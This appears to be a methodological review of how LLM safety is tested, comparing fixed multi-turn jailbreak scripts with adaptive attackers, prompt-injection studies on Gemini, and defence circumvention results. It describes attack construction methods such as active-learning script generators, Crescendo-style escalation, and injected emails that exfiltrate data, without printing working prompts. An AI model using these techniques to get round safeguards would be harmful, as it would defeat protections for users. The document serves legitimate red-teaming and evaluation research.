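MultiBreak addresses the lack of variety by training a model to write the scripts. Song's group combined 3,010 harmful goals and 2,201 multi-turn scripts from earlier datasets, then used a form of active learning, in which a model's results determine what it trains on next. Each round has four steps.

1. A generator, fine-tuned on scripts that have already worked, writes new scripts of two to six messages for the goals in the pool.
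2. Four small open models receive the scripts, and several judges assess the replies. Let a be the share of these verdicts that are successes.
3. If a is at least 75% and the script is still close enough in meaning to its goal, it joins the set. If a is lower but the verdicts disagree enough, another model rewrites the script and it gets a second chance. The researchers discard the rest.
4. Goals with an accepted script leave the pool, and the generator trains on the enlarged set.

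The measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the yes-or-no verdicts, √(a(1 − a)), where a is the fraction of successes. It exceeds the threshold of 0.2 when a is between about 4% and 96%, so in practice a single success among the verdicts triggers a rewrite.

The loop adapts across attempts, but the 10,389 finished scripts are fixed. They cover 2,665 goals in 26 categories of harm. With one attempt per script and Llama Guard as the judge, they succeeded between 68% and 83% of the time on five targets. The paper's abstract reports a lead over the next-best dataset of 54 percentage points on DeepSeek-R1-7B and 34.6 on GPT-4.1-mini. Those leads were also measured with Llama Guard, and they fall to 3 and 10 points when GPT-4o-mini is the judge.

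Neither judge is reliable on DeepSeek's replies. In a human-labelled sample, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless replies, and the GPT-based judge agreed with the human labels only 13% of the time. Even when a fixed set holds the messages constant, the size of the measured difference can depend on the choice of judge.

Song and colleagues also compared scripts of two to six turns with single-turn attacks on the same goals, and report that the advantage of the multi-turn scripts grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single-turn attacks did worst, six-turn scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points. But a different program wrote the single-turn attacks, and the multi-turn scripts were included because they had already succeeded on similar models.

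A smaller experiment in the appendix avoids much of this problem. The researchers took 50 harmful requests unlike those in the set and had the trained generators turn them into scripts.

| Target | Single request | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Extra turns still help on the new requests, though much less, and on Llama the longest scripts do worse than the medium-length ones. The success rates are also far below the 68% to 83% in the main results. The new requests may be harder, but selection very likely explains much of the drop. The main results cover scripts that had already worked on at least three of four models, so they don't estimate how often a new script would work.

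The comparison with live attackers calls for the same caution. With one attempt per goal on GPT-4.1-mini, MultiBreak succeeded 71% of the time, against 50% for X-Teaming and 38% for ActorAttack (also known as ActorBreaker). MultiBreak's failed attacks had already been removed during construction, whereas the live attackers had to succeed with a new attack. This filtering helps a developer who wants a demanding test that is easy to rerun, but it makes the comparison uneven because it leaves out the attempts spent building the set.

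Selection also changes the mix of harms in the set. High-risk regulated advice, which includes medical, legal and financial advice, made up 8% of the original goals and 25% of the final scripts, while fraud fell from 20% to 9%. Judges disagree especially often on parts of regulated advice. On unlicensed legal or governance advice, agreement between two of the judges fell to 22%. An overall score therefore gives extra weight to an area where it is often unclear whether the target failed.

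### Saturation and contamination

A test set becomes saturated when nearly every new model passes nearly every item. In the GPT-5 system card (2025), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI calls its standard set of disallowed requests "relatively saturated" and no longer useful for detecting small improvements. If one model fails five of 1,000 items and its successor fails three, the comparison depends on two replies.

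OpenAI replaced an earlier fixed test set with another fixed one, called Production Benchmarks. The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant describes these as conversations representative of difficult examples from real use, built around cases that OpenAI's existing models had not yet handled well. Choosing cases this way makes the test difficult again, but it can bias the first comparison between an older model and its successor. Because replies vary at random, some items enter the set only because a model happened to fail once. That model would do somewhat better on a second run, so part of its successor's apparent progress may come from the same random variation. Rerunning the older model on the finished set corrects for this, which is easy when the messages are fixed. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI also added simulated users that react to the model being tested, and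 it calls this more rigorous than its earlier static multi-turn tests.

Contamination is harder to detect than saturation, which is visible in the scores. If test items or close copies of them enter a model's training data, the model can learn to refuse those items without becoming safer in general, and the resulting scores may look like steady progress.

*RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that the supplied documents cannot answer, gives a mathematical version of the objection. Let Δ be the amount by which training on the test has shifted the expected score, and n the number of items. For any tolerated error ε smaller than Δ,

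P(error > ε) ≥ 1 − 2 exp( −2n(Δ − ε)² )

Suppose contamination makes a model look ten points safer than it is, and the tester can tolerate an error of five. With 1,000 items, the measured score will be off by more than five points at least 98.7% of the time. Adding items makes this more certain, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from contamination. The proposed remedy is to generate fresh items for every round. This works only if the new items differ from the old ones in whatever the model has learned, and changing the topic while keeping a familiar five-message template may not achieve that.

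*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a public filter for detecting attacks had a perfect F1 score of 1.0 on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored 0 on 200 examples it had not seen. F1 combines how many attacks a filter catches with how many of its alarms are correct. This result is for a filter, not a chat model, and memorisation may not explain the whole drop because the two tests may differ in more than novelty.

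Some evidence also suggests that old fixed tests keep some of their value. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models' scores on established refusal tests with their scores on newly generated items. The average of the established tests correlated with the new results at about 0.73. Correlations for individual tests ranged from −0.06 to 0.68, so a single test could be almost useless as a predictor. Correlation also reflects only the order of the models, so it would not reveal contamination that made all of them look ten points safer.

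### Freezing what attacks find

*Jailbreak Distillation* presents a method for building a fixed set of test prompts that is meant to be easy to replace. Its developers run existing attacks on a few development models, keep the prompts that work on several of them, and send that set unchanged to every model being evaluated. When the set becomes outdated, they can rerun the process with newer attacks or models.

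Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues used four open models with seven to nine billion parameters as development models: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They ran four single-turn and four multi-turn attacks on 200 HarmBench goals and selected 500 prompts for each set. They compared three selection rules with a random draw. RankBySuccess takes the prompts that break the most development models. BestPerGoal goes through the goals in turn, each time taking the prompt that breaks the most models not yet broken on that goal. CombinedSelection takes the best prompt for every goal and fills the remaining places using RankBySuccess.

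They judge the finished sets by three criteria:

- Effectiveness is the average attack success rate across the evaluation models.
- Separability is the share of pairs of evaluation models whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. With ten models there are 45 pairs.
- Diversity has two measures: the share of the original goals that the set includes, and the share on which at least one prompt succeeds, averaged over the models.

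| Set | Effectiveness | Separability | Goals included | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 18.4% | 75.6% | 100% | 18.4% |
| CoSafe, an earlier multi-turn set | 32.5% | 53.3% | 100% | 33.2% |
| Single-turn, random draw | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% | 66.7% |
| Single-turn, RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| Single-turn, BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% | 85.4% |
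| Single-turn, CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% | 81.0% |
| Multi-turn, random draw | 46.0% | 68.9% | 90.5% | 59.5% |
| Multi-turn, RankBySuccess | 77.5% | 71.1% | 89.5% | 76.1% |
| Multi-turn, BestPerGoal | 64.0% | 62.2% | 100% | 85.5% |
| Multi-turn, CombinedSelection | 78.1% | 80.0% | 100% | 83.0% |

None of the ten evaluation models was used to select the attacks, so the high effectiveness is evidence that attacks found on small open models work on others, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. But the most effective single-turn set separates only 32 of the 45 pairs of models, two fewer than HarmBench's plain requests. A set that breaks almost every model is as poor at telling models apart as one that almost every model resists. Since the main argument for fixed scripts is that they let us compare models, BestPerGoal looks like the better choice for single-turn sets, and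 CombinedSelection for multi-turn sets.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues built a second single-turn set that shared no prompts with the first and compared how the two ranked the ten models. The two rankings differed on 4 of 45 pairs of models, a rank correlation of 0.822. So a developer could replace every prompt after a leak and get much the same ranking. Removing the Llama or Gemma models from development also hardly changed the scores of related evaluation models.

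In MultiBreak, Song and colleagues reran their loop with GPT-OSS-20B as the only development model and tested the 880 resulting scripts on a newer target, GPT-5. With Llama Guard as the judge, the new scripts succeeded 32.4% of the time, compared with 8.7% for MHJ and at most 1% for three other fixed sets. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rates were 54.9% for the new scripts and between 42% and 52% for the older sets. By Llama Guard's scores, renewing the scripts made a nearly saturated test useful again, but by GPT-4o-mini's scores, the older sets had never been close to saturation.

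Renewing the distilled set therefore addresses saturation fairly well, as long as new attacks keep appearing and still work on the development models. It addresses contamination less completely, because every edition uses the same public HarmBench goals, and a model trained to recognise those goals would look safer on every edition. Scores from different editions also aren't directly comparable. To compare this year's model with last year's, the tester has to run both on the same edition, which may be impossible if the older model has been withdrawn.

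A more basic limitation for multi-turn testing is that none of the four multi-turn source attacks, as the researchers ran them, reacts to replies within a conversation. ActorAttack normally can, but they switched that function off. Red Queen fills in a prewritten scenario, Speak Easy splits the request into three questions in advance, and the Context Compliance Attack invents the earlier conversation. The attacks that adapt across attempts are single-turn ones such as Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which an attacker model repeatedly refines a prompt. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether fixed-script versions of attacks like Crescendo would make a good benchmark.

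The multi-turn set also uses the finished-transcript design, supplying the development model's replies and leaving the target to write only the last one. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues checked whether a supplied reply works best on the model that wrote it and found no notable effect, but they tested this only for Speak Easy. Their judge evaluates only the final reply, and they note that it may miss harm spread over several replies.

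The set appears to inherit the blind spots of its sources. In the main comparison, the RankBySuccess single-turn set succeeded only 7.0% of the time against a Llama-3-8B model with the RR defence, the lowest rate among the ten models. The paper also states that every held-out model exceeded 60%, but that refers to a separate group of 13 that doesn't include this model. Against the same kind of defence, human attackers had succeeded on 51.7% of goals and automated Crescendo in 54% of attempts. The judges, goals and budgets differ, so the exact gap means little. But 7.0% is close to the 8.3% that six automated single-turn attacks achieved together in the human study, which suggests that the distilled set measured resistance to the kind of attack it was built from. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues stress that their method does not replace red-teaming.

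## The case for adaptive attackers

People who favor adaptive attackers would expect fixed scripts to miss much of what human attackers find, because a person who wants a harmful answer changes tactics when the model resists. Unlike people who want to compare models, they judge a system's security by how it responds to the best attack a realistic adversary could mount, however many weaker attacks it withstands.

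### The worst case

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies a standard from computer security to machine learning. An evaluation starts from a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows and can do. For a chat assistant, the adversary might want to elicit any of 200 harmful behaviours, know how the safety filter works, and have a hundred conversations to try for each. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a security claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker who could rewrite the model's weights would defeat any filter, however well made.

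Within the threat model, robustness is what Carlini and colleagues call a "negative goal": the defender has to show that no attack works, while the attacker needs only one that does. Let A be the set of attackers the threat model allows, and p(a, g) the chance that attacker a reaches goal g within the budget. With n goals, the worst-case success rate is

W = (1/n) × Σ max p(a, g)

where the sum runs over the goals and the maximum over all attackers in A. A test with a single attacker b estimates (1/n) × Σ p(b, g), which can't be higher than W. A fixed script counts as an attacker here too, one that ignores the replies.

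An adaptive attacker could send the script's messages and ignore the replies, so the best adaptive attacker is at least as strong as the best script. A particular attacker model may still be worse than a good script.

The maximum is inside the sum because an adversary can choose a different attack for each goal. In the human study, the six automated attacks on the DeRTA defence together achieved nearly twice as many goals as the best one alone, and this combined figure is closer to W than the best single attack's figure is.

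Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A test with a million inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system would almost certainly get a perfect score. An adversary who searches for the failure may still find it.

### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers learned to distrust fixed tests while working on image classifiers. An attacker can change a picture's pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find such a change by following the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error responds to small changes in each pixel.

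*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless for finding weaknesses but did not remove the weaknesses. Attacks designed for these seven defeated six completely and one partially. The researchers could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two.

One of the seven defenses re-encoded the pixel values. Its developers tested it with an attack they had built for it and reported that the classifier still labelled 80% of the altered images correctly. A stronger attack reduced this to 30%, lower than the roughly 50% for a model with similar training and no re-encoding. The developers' own results had suggested that their attack was weak, because images altered to fool a different model had lowered accuracy further, to 67%, even though their attack had full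 access to the defended model.

Testers responded by running adaptive attacks, but this did not solve the problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences, most of which had undergone adaptive testing, and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed. They conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence.

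"Adaptive" has a third meaning in this literature. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after a defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. A researcher does the adapting, which may take weeks. Such an attack need not involve a conversation, and an attacker model that reacts to replies does not necessarily qualify.

Russinovich and colleagues thought multi-turn attacks would be hard to collect in a fixed dataset because each later message depends on the particular model's reply. They therefore proposed running Crescendomation against each model as the benchmark.

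Their objection is strongest for attacks that use unpredictable details from the target's replies, and weaker for conversations like their own three-message script, which worked almost every time. Their proposal also conflicts with Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that attacks should be tailored to each defence. Crescendomation reacts to the replies, but it follows the same procedure against every target and has not been tuned to the defence under test.

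### Defences under fixed and adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, brought the argument to language models by testing twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, tuned it and gave it a large computing budget. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority of the twelve.

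Against two defences that work by changing the prompt, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96% with the adaptive attack. PIGuard, a filter, did better than most defences, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 71% of the time. Against another defence, MELON, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

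Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The search therefore missed attacks that people could find. This doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search, because hundreds of people had many more chances and more varied ideas than one program.

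These results make it hard to trust a near-zero score on a fixed test of a defence. They are weaker evidence that reading replies within a conversation helps an attacker, because the automated attacks revised a single text over many attempts, and the researchers also changed the method and the budget.

Google's tests of Gemini are a useful second case because the same team ran both saved attacks and new ones. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) set up a task in which a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar entry. The retrieved text contains instructions to send the user's private information to the attacker. An attack succeeds only if Gemini makes the right function call with the right information, which a program can check exactly.

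Google trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks from its own testing programs. The team then tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, using tools left out of this training. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. They went on to run three attack programs against Gemini 2.5 itself, with these results for stealing a passport number:

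| Task and attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP is Tree of Attacks with Pruning, adapted to this task. The 18% and the 94.6% measure different things. The 18% is an average over many saved prompts and five tools, while the 94.6% is the rate for the best text that one program found for one task, measured on made-up conversations the program had not trained on. The figures in the table are directly comparable, and they show that Gemini 2.5 was harder to attack in all six rows. The results from the saved attacks also showed an improvement, but they did not show that on one task the improvement against the strongest program was only about five points.

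In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences and an undefended model. For each defence, they took the highest success rate among the fixed attacks and the highest among six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

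But the two averages come from different cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on all of them, so He and colleagues chose 40, favouring cases where a simple fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model. If half of the 420 cases were vulnerable in this way and accounted for all the fixed attacks' successes, the fixed attacks' success rate on those cases would be 43.4%, and the gap would disappear. The true share may be quite different, but without the fixed attacks' success rate on the same 40 cases, we can't tell how much of the 20-point gap comes from the attacks.

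In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, using harmful goals from HarmBench. They attacked it with saved adversarial prompts and with two adaptive programs, AutoDAN-Turbo and the multi-turn X-Teaming, which refined their prompts using the defended model's responses.

| Defence | Saved prompts | X-Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
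|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 39.9% | 97.9% |

The adaptive programs were stronger attacks than the saved prompts even without a filter (top row). Adding the filter removed about two-thirds of the successes with saved prompts, a fifth of those with X-Teaming and almost none with AutoDAN-Turbo. A developer who had tested only with the saved prompts would have greatly overestimated the filter's value.

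Le and colleagues also left two newer models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, out of their main fixed-test comparison because they almost never failed even without a defence. The adaptive programs still succeeded against these undefended models 16% to 30% of the time. Both this study and the one by He and colleagues propose a new defence, which gives the researchers some reason to choose comparisons that make older defences look weak.

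### Tests of whole models

TEMPEST is an attack program that runs several conversations at once, drops the unpromising ones and changes strategy when the target resists. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, tested it on ten models that were current in December 2025, using the 100 JailbreakBench goals on each. It achieved between 96% and 100% of the goals on six models and between 42% and 78% on the other four. The attack was still nearly as effective as in the original study eight months earlier. Defenders of adaptive testing can cite this as an advantage over a saved list of messages, because the program writes new ones for each model.

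The study didn't compare TEMPEST with a fixed script, so its results don't show how much adapting to the target's replies contributed. On the two models where TEMPEST reached every goal, adapting apparently contributed very little. Mistral Large 3 received only 115 messages across all 100 goals, and the successful attacks needed one message each. Gemma 3 12B also typically failed on the first message. The attacker model could have written nearly all of those messages beforehand.

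Adapting to replies may have mattered more on the resistant models, but those models also received more messages. Young describes a budget of six branches with up to five turns each, which suggests at most 30 messages per goal, yet GPT-OSS 20B received about 80. The reported average of 22.7 turns for MiniMax M2 is easy to mistake for the length of a conversation, but no branch could exceed five turns.

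The judging adds some uncertainty. DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker model, the main judge and one of the ten targets. Young compared its verdicts with those of Llama Guard 3 on 500 conversations, and they matched on 78.8%. Only DeepSeek judged 74 of the conversations harmful, and only Llama Guard judged another 32 harmful. If Llama Guard was always right, the success rate in that sample was about eight points too high. That would be a large error, but it couldn't account for the difference between 42% and 100%.

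*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. It was published by Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, and an adaptive attacker made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in the single-turn test and from 7.89% to 88.30% in the multi-turn test. The rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro.

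By contrast, three Amazon Nova models had lower multi-turn rates than single-turn rates. Nova Micro had the highest single-turn rate of the 15 models, but its multi-turn rate was only 30.85%. So a model's single-turn rate was a poor guide to its multi-turn rate, which could be higher or lower. Conley and Chang conclude that developers should publish both, which seems sensible whatever the cause of the differences.

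The cause is unclear because several things changed at once. In the multi-turn test, the conversations were longer, and the attacker could read the replies and had more chances to succeed. The single-turn prompts also came from a fixed bank that Cisco's team had assembled partly from prompts with high success rates. The unit of counting differed too, with nearly five "attacks" per conversation on average. Conley and Chang call their design "comparative rather than causal".

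More tries alone could produce differences of this size. If every single-turn attempt on GPT-5.4 had an independent 2.74% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 24% of the time, almost exactly the multi-turn rate. For Gemini 3 Pro, seven attempts at 18.10% would give 75%. Real attempts are less independent than this, and some goals are much harder than others, so retries may not explain the result. But because they could, the two rates can't establish that reading replies helps the attacker. Testing that requires an experiment in which the attacker gets the same number of messages with and without the replies.

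### When the attack fails

The main objection to adaptive testing is that low scores are hard to interpret. If an attacker model reaches 5% of its goals, the target may be robust, or the attacker may be weak because it refuses to write attacks or keeps repeating a few tactics. With a fixed script, the tester at least knows which messages the target withstood.

Defenders mostly accept this, and conclude less from a failed attack than the score might suggest. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an empirical test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". In the notation above, a test with attacker b gives a lower bound on W, for that attacker and that budget. The bound holds only if b stays within the threat model, and judge errors or chance can push the measured rate above the true rate.

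The Gemini table shows how loose the bound can be. On the calendar task, a tester using only Beam Search would have reported a 0% attack success rate against Gemini 2.5, while one using only Actor-Critic would have reported 59.6% and one using only TAP 94.6%. Earlier tests of the circuit-breaker defence (RR) also understated its vulnerability. Human attackers and automated Crescendo each succeeded about half the time, but Nasr and colleagues later achieved a 100% success rate on HarmBench with an attack program trained against the defence.

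The choice of attack program can also change which model appears safer. In Le and colleagues' tests of the two newer models without defenses, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded more often against GLM-5.2 than against Kimi K3 (30.3% to 19.4%). X-Teaming succeeded more often against Kimi K3 (28.1% to 15.6%), so neither program alone could establish which model is safer.

Testers can catch some weak adaptive attacks by comparing them with fixed ones. An adversary who can adapt can also choose not to, so an adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one can't be the best available. Shi and colleagues tried three attack programs against eight defences on Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks optimised against the undefended model did better than attacks optimised against the defended one. They suspect that these defences left the weaknesses in place but made it harder for the programs to search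 for a good attack, much as happened with image classifiers in 2018. Testers can avoid underestimating the attacker in this way by running both kinds of attack and counting the better result.

Another check is to run the attacker on a target known to be weak. TEMPEST reached every goal on two models, so its 42% success rate on Kimi K2 Thinking isn't due to a general inability to attack. A program better suited to models that reason at length might still do much better.

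Researchers disagree more about how large the attacker's budget should be. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computing power, and they consider a defence no more robust if it takes ten seconds to break instead of one. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, don't expect training to make a model immune, and they value defences that make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect. A provider that suspends accounts after repeated attempts can reasonably include a limit on attempts in its threat model. If the budget is unlimited and every model eventually fails, the success rate no longer distinguishes between them, and the effort needed to reach a goal is a more informative measure.

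## Whether reacting to replies helps, or only trying more often

In many comparisons, including Cisco's of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, the adaptive attacker receives the target model's replies and also gets more tries, so either could explain its higher success rate.

Some notation helps to separate them. Let S be the share of goals an attacker reaches with one try, B(K) the share it reaches with K tries if it never sees a reply, and A(K) the share it reaches with K tries if it sees every reply. Then

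A(K) − S = [ B(K) − S ] + [ A(K) − B(K) ]

The first bracket is the gain from trying more often, and the second is the gain from reacting to replies. Most studies measure A(K) and S, which give only the sum of the two gains.

In *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) had the model Grok-3-mini rewrite harmful requests from AdvBench and send them to a chat model. When a message failed, Grok-3-mini read the reply and wrote a follow-up in the same conversation, for up to five turns. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five. Reddy and colleagues credit the increase to the adaptive exchange, but an attacker that never read the replies and had an independent 35% chance on each of five tries would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65^5).

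Goals differ in difficulty, so blind retries would do worse than 88%, and reacting to replies may have made up the difference. The growing conversation may also have changed the target's behaviour by itself. Dividing the 51 points among these causes would require a condition in which the attacker sends five messages without seeing any replies.

### Fifteen rounds, with and without a record

The benchmark by Jain and colleagues comes closer to such a condition. In each of its 21 tasks, the attacker controls one piece of the material the target works with. In one task, the target accepts or rejects conference papers based on their review scores, and the attacker writes the rebuttal for a paper that scored too low. The attack succeeds if the target accepts the paper, which a program can check. Eleven tasks involve manipulated material of this kind, six involve leaks of private data, and the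 other four cover insecure output, software packages and the extraction of hidden instructions.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as attacker and as target, which makes nine pairings. With five contests per task and pairing, there were 945 contests of up to 15 rounds, in which only the attacker remembered the earlier rounds. These are the shares of contests that the attackers had won by a given round:

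| Rounds | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Only three opening messages succeeded, a rate of 0.3%, so a test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing. Extra tries alone would also raise the success rate, but perhaps not to the measured 11.4%. At 0.3% each, 15 independent opening messages would succeed at least once in 4.7% of contests. But with only three successes to go on, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, and 15 tries would then succeed in 13% of contests.

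The timing of the successes is a little more informative. In rounds 2 and 3, just after the attackers had seen their first replies, they won about 1.7% of the remaining contests per round, five times the rate in round 1. After that the rate stayed below 1%. This pattern fits the idea that the attackers learned something useful from the first replies and the easier contests then dropped out. But the round 1 rate may also be low because an attacker with many rounds ahead can use its opening message to probe. Jain and colleagues calculated the one-round rates from the 15-round contests and did not run a separate one-round test. They had also revised the tasks during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which means some of the gap is built into the benchmark.

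They then controlled for the number of tries on three tasks, with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as attackers and targets. The attackers had 15 tries per contest, whether or not they were given the record of earlier rounds. The attackers won 13 of 36 contests with the record and none without it. Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in ten thousand experiments.

The control removed more than the replies, so reacting to them may not explain the whole difference between 13 of 36 and 0 of 36, and these results can't simply be treated as A(15) and B(15). The attackers without a record also couldn't see the results of the check or their own earlier messages, so they could have written much the same opening message all 15 times. At a 0.3% success rate per opening message, all 36 contests would fail about 18% of the time, so a zero is unsurprising.

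The experiment doesn't include an attacker that can see its own earlier messages but not the replies. Such an attacker could avoid repeating itself, and that alone might have won it some of those 13 contests.

The result may also be unusual for the benchmark. The three tasks were ones where attackers did fairly well, winning 26% of the contests on them in the main experiment. Opus 4.6 accounted for 11 of the 13 wins, in 18 contests, while GPT-5.4 won only 2 of its 18. The ability to profit from a record may therefore depend heavily on the attacker model. (In two of the wins the target approved code that the attacker had in fact repaired, which arguably isn't a failure. Without them, the score is 11 to 0.)

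In the memory experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% against a target without memory to 31.5% against one with memory, but most of that drop came from one of the three tasks, in which the target extracts action items from meeting notes. The attacker's wins on that task fell from 13 in 18 contests to 1. On the other two tasks together, they fell only from 18 in 36 to 16.

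When the attacker's instructions were written for a continuing dialogue, the target's memory had the opposite effect. The attacker won 3.7% of contests against the target without memory and 14.8% against the target with it. With both sets of instructions, the attacker did better when the target's memory matched the kind of conversation the instructions were written for. A mismatch may therefore explain part of the original drop, which weakens the evidence that failed attempts make a target more resistant. The results do show that 15 turns in one conversation are not equivalent to 15 fresh conversations, even if the number of messages is the same.

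### Taking attacks apart

Zhang and colleagues approached the question by varying the budget and by exchanging parts between attacks. Their framework, MT-JailBench, divides an attack into five modules:

- The strategy is the general plan, such as a persona or a sequence of topics.
- Prompt generation turns the plan into messages, either all in advance or one at a time.
- The evaluation function is the judge, whose verdicts can also guide the attack.
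- Prompt refinement rewords a message that has failed.
- Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

They ran five published attacks on 159 HarmBench goals, using the same attacker model throughout. The generous budget allowed 50 exchanges with the target per goal, and the limited budget allowed 10. Conversations could have up to five turns under either budget. The last four columns give success rates as scored by each attack's own judge.

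| Attack | What else the generous budget added | GPT-4o, generous | GPT-4o, limited | GPT-5, generous | GPT-5, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 10 retries per turn, not 3 | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| Chain of Attack | a choice of 3 plans, more rewordings | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| ActorBreaker | 5 plans, not 1 | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 3 plans to merge, more retries at the start | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
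| X-Teaming | 10 strategies, not 1 | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |

Without restarts, ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes on both targets. It builds each plan around a different person or thing connected with the goal. When a plan fails, it moves to another without working out why, so restarts help mostly by giving it more tries. Five independent tries, each with a 30.8% chance of success, would reach 84% of the goals. ActorBreaker reached 64.8%, so the extra tries are more than enough to explain the improvement. The shortfall is presumably due to goals that none of the plans can achieve.

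Crescendo appears not to need the larger budget. With the smaller one, its success rate was five points higher on GPT-4o, a difference that chance could easily produce with 159 goals, and 3.2 points lower on Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Crescendo searches efficiently. However, the larger budget allowed more retries within a conversation, not more conversations. Crescendo does benefit from starting more new conversations, as the gap on GPT-4 between its average success rate (56%) and its rate of succeeding at least once (98%) showed.

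Zhang and colleagues started with the Crescendo attack and replaced one module at a time with its counterpart from another attack. They used GPT-4o as the target and allowed 20 exchanges per goal. Replacing the message generator reduced the success rate substantially, while replacing the refinement or flow control module had a more moderate effect.

Crescendo and X-Teaming, which write their messages during the conversation, outperformed the three attacks that plan ahead when Zhang and colleagues combined the limited budget with a stricter rule requiring three judges to agree on a success. On GPT-4o, they achieved 67% and 60% of the goals, compared with 18% to 45% for the other three. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming may make better use of the target's replies.

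That is plausible, but the generators differ in much more than timing. They also have different instructions and examples, and they lead to different kinds of conversation. None of the five attacks is a pure fixed script, either. The three planners reword a message after a failure, and in the exchange experiment their messages ran with Crescendo's refinement, which reads the target's replies. The experiment therefore compares more reacting with less, since every condition includes some. The framework defines generators with a setting for planned or live writing, so running Crescendo's own generator both ways, with refinement switched off, would have been a much cleaner test than replacing it with another attack's.

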